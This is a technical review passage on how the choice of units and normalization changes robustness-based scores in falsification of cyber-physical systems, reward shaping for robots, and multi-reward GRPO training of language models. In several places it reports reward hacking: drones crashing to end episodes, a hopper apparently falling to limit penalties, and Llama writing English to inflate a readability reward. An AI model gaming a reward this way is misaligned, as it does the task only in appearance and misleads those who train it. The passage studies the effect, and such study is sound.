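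### Why equal magnitudes can make the search worse

An obvious remedy is to bring the signals to a similar size before combining them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the specifications that limit both speed and engine speed. Multiplying the speed by 10 turns a limit of 135 into 1,350, which has the same order of magnitude as 4,780. For the five rescaled specifications, Breach's average fell from 11.2 successes to 0.4. (The paper compares 0.4 with 14.1, the average for all eight specifications of this kind, including three easier ones that it did not rescale.)

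The factor of 0.01 made the two signals much less similar in size, yet it gave an average of 29.6. It worked because small speed margins make the minimum follow the speed limit, which the car can break. When the signals were similar in size, the engine's limit had more influence, and the search spent its time trying to break a limit that it could not.

A more careful normalization would probably have failed too. Dividing each margin by its threshold has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the speed by 4,780/135, or about 35. Breach found almost no violations with a smaller factor, 10, or a larger one, 1,000. Effective-range scaling, as Peltomäki and Porres define it, would not change which requirement determines the minimum, because it rescales the score after the raw margins have been compared.

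Rescaling did harm here because the requirement with the larger numbers happened to be unbreakable. If the car had been able to break its engine limit but not its speed limit, rescaling speed by a factor of 10 would probably have helped. The right scale therefore depends on which requirement the system can violate, and a tester usually doesn't know that in advance. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues later examined rescaling in a separate paper, *On the Effectiveness of Signal Rescaling in Hybrid System Falsification* (2021).

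Changing how the margins are combined would not necessarily help either. Under the product rule, halving the engine's margin from 20 to 10 rpm lowers the score as much as halving the speed margin does. A search that minimizes the product could therefore still push toward the unbreakable limit, whatever the units.

### A bandit that chooses the requirement

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to keep the margins separate and let an algorithm learn which requirement to pursue. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Here each requirement is a machine, and playing it means trying to violate that requirement.

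For two requirements joined by "and", the method repeats these steps:

1. The bandit algorithm chooses one of the requirements.
2. CMA-ES proposes an input, using only the results of earlier attempts on that requirement.
3. The tool simulates the system and calculates the robustness of the chosen requirement alone.
4. If the result is negative, the search ends, because breaking either requirement violates the whole specification. Otherwise, the tool updates the reward for that requirement.

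The reward is the relative improvement so far,

(highest robustness − latest robustness) / highest robustness.

If the speed margin has fallen from 50 to 20, the reward is 0.6. Multiplying all speeds by 10 changes the margins to 500 and 200, but the reward is still 0.6. If the engine's margin has fallen from 1,000 to 980, its reward is 0.02, so the rewards favor concentrating on speed.

A large relative improvement does not guarantee that a requirement is breakable, however. An engine margin that falls from 1,000 to 10 earns a reward of 0.99 even if it can never reach zero. For this reason, the algorithm must also keep trying the other requirement. The better of the two bandit algorithms in the paper, UCB1, chooses the requirement with the highest value of

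average reward + *c*√(2 ln(*k* − 1)/*N*),

where *k* is the number of the current attempt, *N* is how often the algorithm has already tried that requirement, and *c* is a positive constant. The second term is larger for requirements that it has tried less often.

None of these steps depends on the units. The rewards are ratios, and CMA-ES uses only the order of the inputs it compares, which doesn't change when a single requirement is rescaled. So the differences between 29, 27, 29 and 27 successes in the first table are probably due to chance.

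To violate two requirements joined by "or", an input must break both at the same moment. The method measures the chosen requirement only at moments when the other is broken. This works if each requirement is fairly easy to break separately. If the other requirement is never broken, the method has nothing to measure and the search has no guidance.

Over all 60 versions, the bandit method succeeded in 82 percent of searches and Breach in 47 percent. Units explain only part of this difference, because the bandit method also had a higher average in all 11 groups of specifications that Zhang and colleagues tested without rescaling. They attribute part of its advantage to broader exploration. Comparing each method with itself across scaling factors gives better evidence about units. With the limits on speed and engine speed, Breach's average ranged from 0.2 to 29.6 depending on the scaling factor,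 while the bandit method's stayed between 27.6 and 29.4.

### From breaking one requirement to satisfying them all

A learning agent that maximizes robustness compares margins in the same way as Breach. The falsification experiments are therefore good evidence that changing a unit can redirect such an agent towards a different requirement, even one the system cannot break.

Rescaling experiments in automated testing do not show which tradeoff a trained policy would reach. A search ends at its first violation, and changing the units does not change what counts as a violation. Training usually continues after the agent has satisfied every requirement. It then equalizes the scaled margins, so the final behaviour depends on the units.

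An agent also cannot concentrate on one requirement, because it has to satisfy them all. In *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020) used falsification tools in reverse, to search for inputs that satisfy several requirements at once. They point out that the bandit method does not apply to this task. When used this way, Breach maximizes the minimum margin, as a learner would.

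The paper's main example compares three inputs to a simulated car that must reach third gear within 30 seconds without exceeding 2,400 rpm or a speed of 60. With input A, the driver holds the brake down and never touches the throttle. Input B uses moderate throttle and no brake.

| Input | Engine margin (rpm) | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
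| B | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| C | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

A has the highest minimum, although the car barely moves. B comes much closer to what the designer wants, since it meets two requirements and exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm. B ranks below A because a shortfall of two gears counts as −2, while an excess of 9 rpm counts as −9. If the designer recorded engine speed in thousands of rpm, the minimums would be −2, −0.009 and −1, making B the best input and A the worst.

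Sato and colleagues replace the margins with ranks. They choose one requirement as the objective, here the engine limit, and treat the others as constraints. Within each batch, they rank the inputs by how badly they violate each constraint, with all those that satisfy it tied for first place, and by how many constraints they violate. They then add up each input's ranks. If at least one input satisfies all the constraints, they include the rank on the objective in every input's total. The input with the lowest total is the best.

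B ranks first for speed, gear and the number of violations, and second for the engine, so its ranks total 5. Rescaling any requirement leaves these ranks unchanged. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so an input that misses a limit by 10 rpm can have the same rank as one that misses it by 1,000. The total also depends on which other inputs are in the batch.

Sato and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the engine limit. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 20. The Breach column is for a version of Breach that uses the same CMA-ES implementation as the ranking method.

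| Engine limit (rpm) | Breach | Ranking, engine limit as objective | Ranking, gear as objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,400 | 7 | 19 | 6 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The ranking method helped considerably, but only with a suitable objective. With gear as the objective, it did no better than Breach. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the requirement that seems hardest to satisfy, so the designer still has to judge the requirements' difficulty, but not their units.

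This experiment isolates the effect of scale less well than the one from 2019, because Sato and colleagues did not run the same task in different units. They report that Breach's failed searches tended to stop because the gear margin came to determine the score and was hard to improve. Gears change in whole steps, so small changes to an input often leave the gear margin the same, whatever unit it is measured in. Some of the ranking method's advantage may come from handling these steps better.

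The other tasks give mixed evidence. In one, both requirements concerned speed and so shared a unit. The ranking method succeeded 13 or 15 times, depending on the objective, and Breach succeeded 16 times, as expected if ranking mainly helps with differences in scale. But ranking also gave no clear advantage on two easier tasks that combined speed with engine speed.

### Later approaches to scoring

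Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues mention Monte Carlo tree search as a recent response to the scale problem in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*. This method explores a tree of choices and returns more often to the branches that have given good results. They also compared 11 ways of scoring a specification on five falsification tasks, and none was consistently the best.

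One of the 11 methods replaces every margin with 100 or −100 according to its sign, which makes the score independent of units. Without the size of the margins, the search often took longer. It needed 205 simulations to make a car exceed 100 miles per hour, compared with 65 for the classical minimum, and 127 instead of 26 to make a projectile hit a forbidden area. In separate tests with an automatic transmission, there was one requirement that it did not violate in any of ten runs, while the classical minimum violated it in eight. On most of the other requirements, the two were about equally successful.

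Chen and colleagues also found that multiplying the margins at every moment of a trajectory, as some of their scoring rules do, sometimes gave results near or above the largest number the computer could handle. For example, 200 margins of 100 have a product of 10^400, while standard computer arithmetic stops at about 10^308. In a unit 100 times as large, each margin would be 1 and so would the product. The choice of unit can therefore affect a product in practice, even though it does not affect the ranking in theory.

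*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models to search for violations. It focuses the search on the critical time, the moment in the trajectory that determines the robustness. In one example, lowering the signal at that moment reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54. For a formula with "until", the method takes the critical time from whichever part has the smaller robustness. If the two parts have different units, this comparison depends on the scale of each. For example, if one part reaches its lowest margin at second 4 and the other at second 12, a change of unit could switch the critical time between them. The language model would then try to change a different quantity at a different moment.

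## Experiments with agents trained on formal specifications

Several groups have trained agents on scores that mix units. These experiments can show how an agent behaves after training, which falsification experiments cannot. Most of the groups used only one scaling, so their experiments are better evidence that such training works than of how much the scaling matters.

### A robot that puts bread in a toaster

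Li and colleagues trained Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The robot had to eventually reach the slot without ever hitting the table or the toaster. It also had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts, each about six seconds long.

For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand. It penalized distance from the slot and rewarded distance from the toaster. It also penalized an open gripper until the arm came within 3 centimetres of the slot, and a closed gripper after that. They tuned its three coefficients manually because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was not feasible.

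The robot succeeded in all 10 test trials with the logic-based reward, but with the hand-built reward it never learned when to open the gripper and failed the task. The 10 successes are also compatible with a true success rate of about 75 percent. The learning curves are weaker evidence than the difference in final behaviour because they compare both versions by robustness, which only one was trained to maximize.

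The gripper's position runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (open), while the arm's position is apparently in metres, since 3 centimetres appears as 0.03 in the hand-built reward. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand to match the others. Without that step, a half-open gripper that should be closed would have a margin of roughly −50, while an arm half a metre from the slot would have a margin of about −0.5. The minimum would then be the gripper's margin, so nearly all the early learning would focus on the gripper.

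They warn that if one requirement's score changes on a different scale from the rest, the agent may optimize only that requirement and fail to improve on the others. They left automatic normalization to future work. They report no run without the manual rescaling, so the experiment does not measure how much a bad scale would have hurt learning.

### Rewards from a verified speed controller

Qian and Mitsch addressed the scaling problem directly in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They started from a model of a train protection system that combines a controller's decisions with the train's continuous motion. A theorem prover can show that every run of such a model is safe, and a tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a monitor, a formula that checks whether the verified model allows an action.

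They applied the monitor to a simulated car that can accelerate or brake by up to 3 m/s². The monitor accepts an action in any of these cases:

1. The car is at or below its speed limit and has enough distance left to slow down to a target speed.
2. The car is at or above the limit, is not accelerating, and has enough distance left.
3. The car no longer has enough distance, and it is braking at exactly 3 m/s².

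Qian and Mitsch turned the monitor into a score using the classical rules, taking the minimum margin within each case and the maximum across cases. They made one exception, for equations such as "braking at exactly 3". An equation can never hold with room to spare, so its margin is at most zero, and a plain minimum would keep its case from scoring above zero however large the other margins were. They therefore ignored an equation's margin when the equation held.

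The score mixes m/s, m/s² and metres. Suppose the car is 0.3 m/s over the limit and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², with plenty of distance left. It fails the first case by 0.3 and the second by 0.5, and it is far from meeting the third. The score is the maximum, which corresponds to the smallest failure, so the speed sets it at −0.3. If speed margins are in km/h, the first failure becomes 1.08, and the acceleration sets the score at −0.5.

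Qian and Mitsch note that a monitor combines such quantities without showing which of them matter most. For example, a car that brakes better than the model assumes technically violates the model, but a designer would not want to penalize that as heavily as speeding.

### Scaling one component without changing its sign

Their remedy is a scaling function C that preserves the sign of a score, and therefore the verdict: C(0) = 0, and C(r) · r > 0 for every other r. A designer can apply C to the whole score or only to some components. To scale only some components, the designer applies C inside every minimum and maximum, and only to terms whose variables all belong to a chosen set. If the set contains the speed and the speed limit, C changes "limit minus speed" but not the braking distance, which also involves position.

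Their main example emphasizes speed. It leaves positive margins alone and changes negative ones as follows:

- In the term "limit minus speed", which is negative when the car is speeding, violations smaller than 1 become their cube root and larger ones become their cube. Both changes make the violation larger.
- In the term "speed minus limit", which is negative when the car is slow, shortfalls smaller than 1 become their cube and larger ones become their cube root. Both changes make the shortfall smaller.

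| Difference from the limit (m/s) | Scaled term when speeding | Scaled term when slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.5 | −0.002 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | −512 | −2 |

These functions themselves depend on the unit because they switch at a value of 1, which is 1 m/s when speed is in m/s but 0.28 m/s when it is in km/h. The unit also changes the relative size of penalties. In m/s, the penalty for speeding by 2 m/s is about 10 times the penalty for speeding by 0.5 m/s. In km/h, the same two violations are 7.2 and 1.8, both above the switch, and the first penalty is 64 times the second. A designer can't correct for this by multiplying the penalties by a constant, which would be enough if the change of unit scaled them all equally.

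Another of their functions cubes every violation of the monitor. This is meant to impose a strong penalty, but it does so only for violations larger than 1, because cubing shrinks smaller ones (0.5 becomes 0.125).

### The driving experiment

The car drove along a road with a limit of 50 km/h for the first 250 metres, 80 km/h for the next 250, 40 km/h for the 250 after that, and then 50 km/h again. Qian and Mitsch compared four kinds of reward:

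- The baseline was an existing reward with hand-weighted penalties for slow driving, energy use, jerky motion and speeding.
- The unscaled reward replaced the speeding penalty with the monitor's score, which counted only when the car violated the monitor.
- The scaled reward applied the functions in the table above to the speed terms.
- The potential-based reward used the monitor's score as a potential, a number attached to each state, and added the change in potential at every step.

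Under potential-based shaping, an agent that raises the potential and later lowers it again gains no extra reward overall, so the shaping can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Changing a unit inside the potential would then affect only how the agent learns. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the learner. Qian and Mitsch set the shaping term's factor to 1, so the guarantee holds exactly only for a learner that doesn't discount later rewards.

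They also configured the monitor in two ways. In the first, the car must slow down to the next limit before that limit begins. In the second, which they designed to encourage unusual behaviour, the car only has to meet the current limit by the end of that limit's zone.

| Reward | Configuration | Epochs until training levelled off | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 3,000 | drove closer to the limit than the others |
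| Unscaled | first | 1,250 | some agents stayed safe, others broke the rules where the limit dropped |
| Unscaled | second | 1,750 | no violation of the monitor |
| Scaled | second | 3,000 | approached 80 km/h at the end of that zone, then violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based | second | 2,250 | no violation of the monitor |

The baseline's learning speed cannot be compared fairly with that of the other agents, because its learning rate was ten times as high. In the second configuration, the agents trained on the three rewards had the same learning rate, and the one with the scaled reward learned the slowest.

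In the second configuration, only the agent with the scaled reward violated the monitor in its final behaviour. At full braking, a car needs about 62 metres to slow from 80 to 40 km/h, so any car that reaches the end of the faster zone at 80 km/h will break the 40 km/h limit. However, the monitor is more lenient than the posted limits. In this configuration, it accepts a car that enters the slower zone too fast if the car doesn't accelerate and can still slow down before the zone ends. The absence of violations by the other two agents therefore does not prove that they obeyed every posted limit.

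Qian and Mitsch take the result as evidence that scaling a component can change an agent's behavior, but their printed formula makes this harder to accept. When the car is slow, the first case always scores at least as high as the second, so softening the slow-driving term never changes the maximum. When the car is speeding, scaling can only increase the penalty or leave it the same. If the car is 2 m/s over the limit and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², for instance, scaling lowers the speed term from −2 to −8, but the score stays at −0.5 because the second case sets it. Larger penalties for speeding should not make the car faster. Unless the monitor in the software differs from the printed one, chance differences between training runs may explain the result just as well as scaling does.

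The evaluation is also too small to be conclusive. It covers one road and one component-wise scaling function, averages five evaluation runs, and omits violation counts. Qian and Mitsch suggest that stronger scaling could fix the unsafe agents in the first configuration, but they did not try it there. They also did not train any agent on the same monitor in different units.

### Scales that the agent's own experience sets

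*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) provides a version of the automatic normalization that Li and colleagues had hoped for. Its agents follow specifications in linear temporal logic, which combines true-or-false statements such as "the robot is holding the red cube". The main reward depends only on whether the agent satisfies or violates its task. To help the agent explore, Cloete and colleagues add a potential based on how close each statement is to being true.

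Each predicate has a raw score *g*, which may be in any unit. They convert it to

ρ = *g* / (*s* + |*g*|),

which always lies between −1 and 1 and equals 0.5 in size when |*g*| = *s*. The scale *s* is the product of two numbers. The first is a quantile of the sizes of *g* early in training. The second starts at 1 and gradually follows the sizes of *g* in recent data, within fixed bounds. The scale stays constant during each episode so that the potentials still cancel.

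Once calibration has begun, changing the unit of *g* multiplies *g* and *s* by the same number, so ρ stays the same. Since ρ always rises with *g*/*s*, the minimum of several scores selects the requirement with the smallest *g*/*s*. The exchange rate between two requirements is therefore the ratio of their typical sizes in the agent's experience, which changes as the agent improves.

Cloete and colleagues tested calibration by fixing every scale at 1 and retraining. One of their environments is a simulated robot arm that picks up cubes and moves them to given positions and orientations. The raw scores for position and orientation are the margin divided by the allowed error, which is 7 centimetres for position and 0.3 radians for orientation. But the raw score for holding a cube is minus the distance to the cube, apparently in metres, until the robot grasps it. With calibration, the scales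 settled at about 0.9 for position, 1.8 for orientation and 0.1 for holding a cube.

With every scale fixed at 1, the agents learned much more slowly and levelled off at a lower success rate. The full method succeeded in 76 to 97 percent of episodes, depending on the task. A second environment, in which two drones fly to target positions, serves as a control. It has only one kind of predicate, whose calibrated scale settled at about 0.8. Performance there was indistinguishable whether the scale was calibrated or fixed at 1.

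The formula shows why the arm performed poorly. The table gives the rise in ρ when the gripper's distance from a cube falls from 10 to 5 centimetres.

| Unit of distance | Scale fixed at 1 | Scale of 10 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.043 | 0.167 |
| Centimetres | 0.076 | 0.167 |
| Millimetres | 0.010 | 0.167 |

With distances in metres, the fixed scale makes the reward for approaching the cube about a quarter as strong as the calibrated scale does. Centimetres would have helped somewhat, but millimetres would have made the problem much worse.

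This weak guidance is a different problem from the exchange rate between two margins. When a task requires the arm to hold a cube at a certain position, the method first guides the arm to grasp the cube and only then considers the position, so the two scores do not compete. Position and orientation do compete, because the method takes the minimum of their scores, and fixing both scales at 1 changes their exchange rate by a factor of two. The experiment does not separate the effect of this change from that of the weak guidance. It also stops the scales from adapting during training, so it tests more than a change of unit.

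Over an episode, the added rewards sum to minus the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. The best policy is therefore the same with either scale. The lower success rate means that the agents had not found this policy by the end of training, so the differences in final behaviour reflect differences in learning.

In the drone environment, Cloete and colleagues also tried guiding agents with a simpler potential that depends only on how many stages of the task remain. Early in training, these agents learned to crash the drones into the boundary, because ending the episode produced an immediate positive reward. They needed about 10 million steps to catch up with agents that had no added guidance.

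Two further tests examined how the scores are combined, separately from their scale. Replacing the minimum and maximum with smooth functions based on products made no meaningful difference in either environment. But when the researchers stopped guiding the arm to grasp the cube first and took a plain minimum of the scores instead, success stalled at about 10 percent. The gripper moved to a point between the cube and its destination, where neither score was very low. Changing the scale would have moved that point, but would not have made the gripper pick up the cube.

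*Video2STL* (2026) trains robots on specifications that a vision-language model generates, and puts a similar normalization into the reward itself. It divides each short-term formula's robustness by a quantile of its magnitude across example trajectories, applies tanh and averages the results. Because this average is part of the reward and not a potential, the choice of quantile can change which behaviour is best as well as how fast the agent learns it.

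### Different scores in the same units

Other experiments keep the units fixed and change the rule that combines the margins. Singh and Saha compared five such rules on six simulated robots, whose specifications all use standard units such as metres and radians. The one-legged hopper, for example, must regularly exceed 0.5 m/s while keeping its height above 0.7 metres and its angle below 1 radian.

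Their own rule for "and" is

(m₁ + … + mₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / *n*,

where δ is a smoothed version of the difference between the largest and smallest margins. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so the rule starts from the average and subtracts more when the margins are far apart. It is not sound. With μ = 0.3, the value they use, margins of −0.1 and 1 give a score of about 0.25, although one requirement fails. Singh and Saha argue that a reward does not need soundness, since an agent can learn good behaviour from a specification that it never fully satisfies.

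The rule depends on units in two ways. The sum compares margins directly, and μ multiplies a difference between margins, so its effect changes with the size of the margins. For the car that must exceed 20 m/s and keep a gap of more than 30 metres, the best speed is about 26.5 m/s when speed is in m/s and 23.6 m/s when it is in km/h. Using the minimum gives similar speeds.

The table shows the average distance each robot covered, in metres. The fourth rule is the operator that Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed in 2020.

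| Robot | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Smooth minimum | 2020 operator | Singh and Saha's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

The new rule produced the greatest distance for every robot. It also kept every robot with a safety requirement safe in at least 99 of 100 test runs. But the half-cheetah's specification has only one requirement, a minimum speed, so the rules had no margins in different units to compare. The large differences between rules for that robot must come from how each rule combines scores over time, or from chance.

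Chance may affect these results a good deal. The spread that Singh and Saha report comes from 100 tests of a trained controller, not from repeated training. They report a distance of 542 metres for the half-cheetah in the table, but 416 metres elsewhere in the paper with the same rule and the same amount of training. The arithmetic-geometric mean may also be at a disadvantage. It is meant for normalized margins, which keep its value between −1 and 1, but it reaches −2.01 in one of their examples.

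The distances partly reflect learning speed, because training stopped after a fixed number of steps. The swimmer was still improving at one million steps and covered 12.6 metres after another half million. The hopper results show more clearly what the minimum rewards. The agents that covered 12.1, 14.0 and 17.3 metres had almost the same average robustness under the classical minimum, 0.68 or 0.69. A hopper with about 0.7 metres of spare height gains nothing under that rule by going faster than about 1.2 m/s, because its speed margin is then no longer the smallest.

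Singh and Saha also varied the hopper's threshold for forward progress. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, it covered 15.9 and 20.7 metres and never fell. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it covered no distance and failed every safety test. They suggest that the higher thresholds forced it to jump too fast, but the lack of any forward movement fits another explanation better. A higher threshold lowers the reward at every step, and in this simulator an episode ends when the hopper falls. If most rewards are negative, the hopper can limit its total penalty by falling at once.

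In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) compared six scores on a simulated robot arm that had to reach three regions in set time windows. They used general-purpose optimizers to adjust nine numbers that set the arm's target positions and the duration of its movements, rather than training a policy.

The experiments measured the share of about 60 attempts that met every requirement, which reflects how quickly a search finds solutions more than how good the final one is. With Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the score, the minimum succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, the 2020 operator in 27 percent, and a smooth score that is also sound in 30 percent. With CMA-ES, the figures were 2, 7 and 4 percent, in the same order, so the differences amount to a few attempts.

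All the requirements concerned position, so the comparison provides no evidence about mixed units. Dhonthi and colleagues found that the arithmetic-geometric mean might not converge unless they normalized the signals. Normalization is difficult for a robot arm because the limits of its reach are complicated to work out. The smooth scores had scaling factors that needed tuning for each problem.

### The missing experiment

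None of these studies changes only a unit and then retrains the agent. Such an experiment may exist among the many papers from 2025 and 2026, but a brief search found none. In the closest test, Cloete and colleagues fixed every scale at 1, which could not change the best policy.

The hopper would be a good subject for an experiment with two groups of agents. Both groups would learn from the classical minimum of the same specification, with speed in m/s. The first would use metres for height and radians for angle, and the second would use centimetres and degrees. In the second group, a typical height margin would be about 70 and an upright hopper's angle margin about 57, so speed would almost always have the smallest margin as long as the hopper stayed upright. The theory predicts that the second group will run faster and stay closer to the height and angle limits.

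The experimenter should convert the thresholds along with the units and change only the reward, not the agent's observations. Each group would need many separate training runs because the half-cheetah's results varied so much. Qian and Mitsch used soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions, as did Singh and Saha. Making the whole reward larger can weaken that bonus, which could look like an effect of units, so a third group should have all its margins multiplied by the same number.

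The experimenter could score every trained agent with both rewards to tell whether the units changed the agents' goals or how well they learned. If each group outscores the other on its own reward, the units have changed what the agents are trying to achieve. If the first group does better on both, the second has failed to learn its task, and longer training might close the gap. Reporting speed, height and angle in their original units would show how much safety the agents had traded for speed.

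## Experiments that train one model on several rewards

Developers now train language models on several scores at once, such as correctness, format, length and safety. Robots also learn from separate rewards for progress, energy use and smooth motion. These rewards rarely come from formal specifications, and the usual method adds them instead of taking their minimum. Experiments with them still help show how units affect learning, because several retrain the same model and change only how the rewards are normalized.

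When rewards are added together, the one that varies most between behaviours has the most influence, whereas in a minimum over requirements that all hold, the requirement with the smallest numbers sets the result.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

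Suppose a model writes four answers. One reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other is a style score out of 10.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Total | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage, style out of 1 | Each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | 0.63 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.28 | −1.26 | −0.55 |
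| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.39 | −0.63 | 0.34 |

When style is scored out of 10, both wrong answers have positive advantages, so the update reinforces them. Dividing the style scores by 10 reverses the signs of all four advantages. It reduces the standard deviation of the style scores from 2.24 to 0.22, while that of the correctness scores stays at 0.5.

Only the spread matters, not the size of the numbers. Adding 1,000 to every style score would change nothing, because GRPO subtracts the average.

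Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage in a large group. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on the update.

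### Readable translations that were not translations

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ (reward − group average of that reward) / (group standard deviation of that reward).

The results in the last column of the table are the same whether style is scored out of 10 or out of 1. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the method's ranking of answers stays the same when each reward is multiplied by its own positive number and shifted by its own constant. The advantages don't change either, so a change of unit has no effect on training.

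The method still sets how many style points a correct answer is worth. In this group the number is 4.5, compared with 1 in the original totals and 10 after dividing style by 10. Answer D, which is wrong but stylish, still has a positive advantage.

In the main experiment, three language models learned to translate from English into Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. A separate language model then judged how often each trained model's translations were better than the original model's.

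| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

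GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama went furthest. It avoided difficult Japanese words to the point of writing in English, and one such output received a readability score of 0.99. The judge's preferences are harder to interpret because Qwen's two scores barely changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8 percent of the time. The judge must have responded to something neither score measures.

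In a test of translation into Chinese, 68.7 percent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after training with GRPO, compared with 5.6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for writing in another language, these figures fell to 1.2 and 0.6 percent. The judge's preference for the trained model over the original rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent with GRPO, and from 71.7 to 74.0 percent with MO-GRPO. Most of the harm therefore required both a dominant readability reward and a way to raise it without translating.

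Another experiment used 50 actions and three rewards with very different amounts of random noise. GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The same action had the highest average for every reward, so there was no trade-off between them, and normalization helped by scaling down the noisiest one.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each translation reward by a fixed standard deviation estimated from earlier data. This is close to a controlled change of units, and it too prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability. They conclude that using a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

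### Separate normalization with more tasks and weights

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward before summing gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of questions, so that using more rewards does not make the updates larger.

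The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |
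| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs. GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some of the easier mathematics tests. When the programming task had a third reward, for code that runs without errors, code from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's was shorter and had fewer bugs.

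Both rewards in the mathematics task are either 0 or 1, but their spreads can differ. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The standard deviations are then 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length. After separate normalization, a correct answer scores 2 higher than a wrong one, while a short answer scores 4.1 higher than a long one. Keeping to the limit therefore counts about twice as much as being correct, although the designer gave the rewards equal weight. This could explain part of GDPO's success in keeping answers short.

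It could also explain why weights had less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. In the example above, halving the weight on length would only make length count as much as correctness. But the weights also had little effect with GRPO, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation that a model tends to maximize the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

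Restricting the length reward to correct answers was more successful. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the original model's 55.4, but overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With this restriction, changing the weight had a predictable effect.

The result for separate normalization is stronger in image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for accuracy, coverage and good language. The original model scored 43.3 on a test of correctness and completeness. Training raised the score to 52.0 when each reward was normalized separately, but lowered it to 38.0 when the rewards were added together before normalization.

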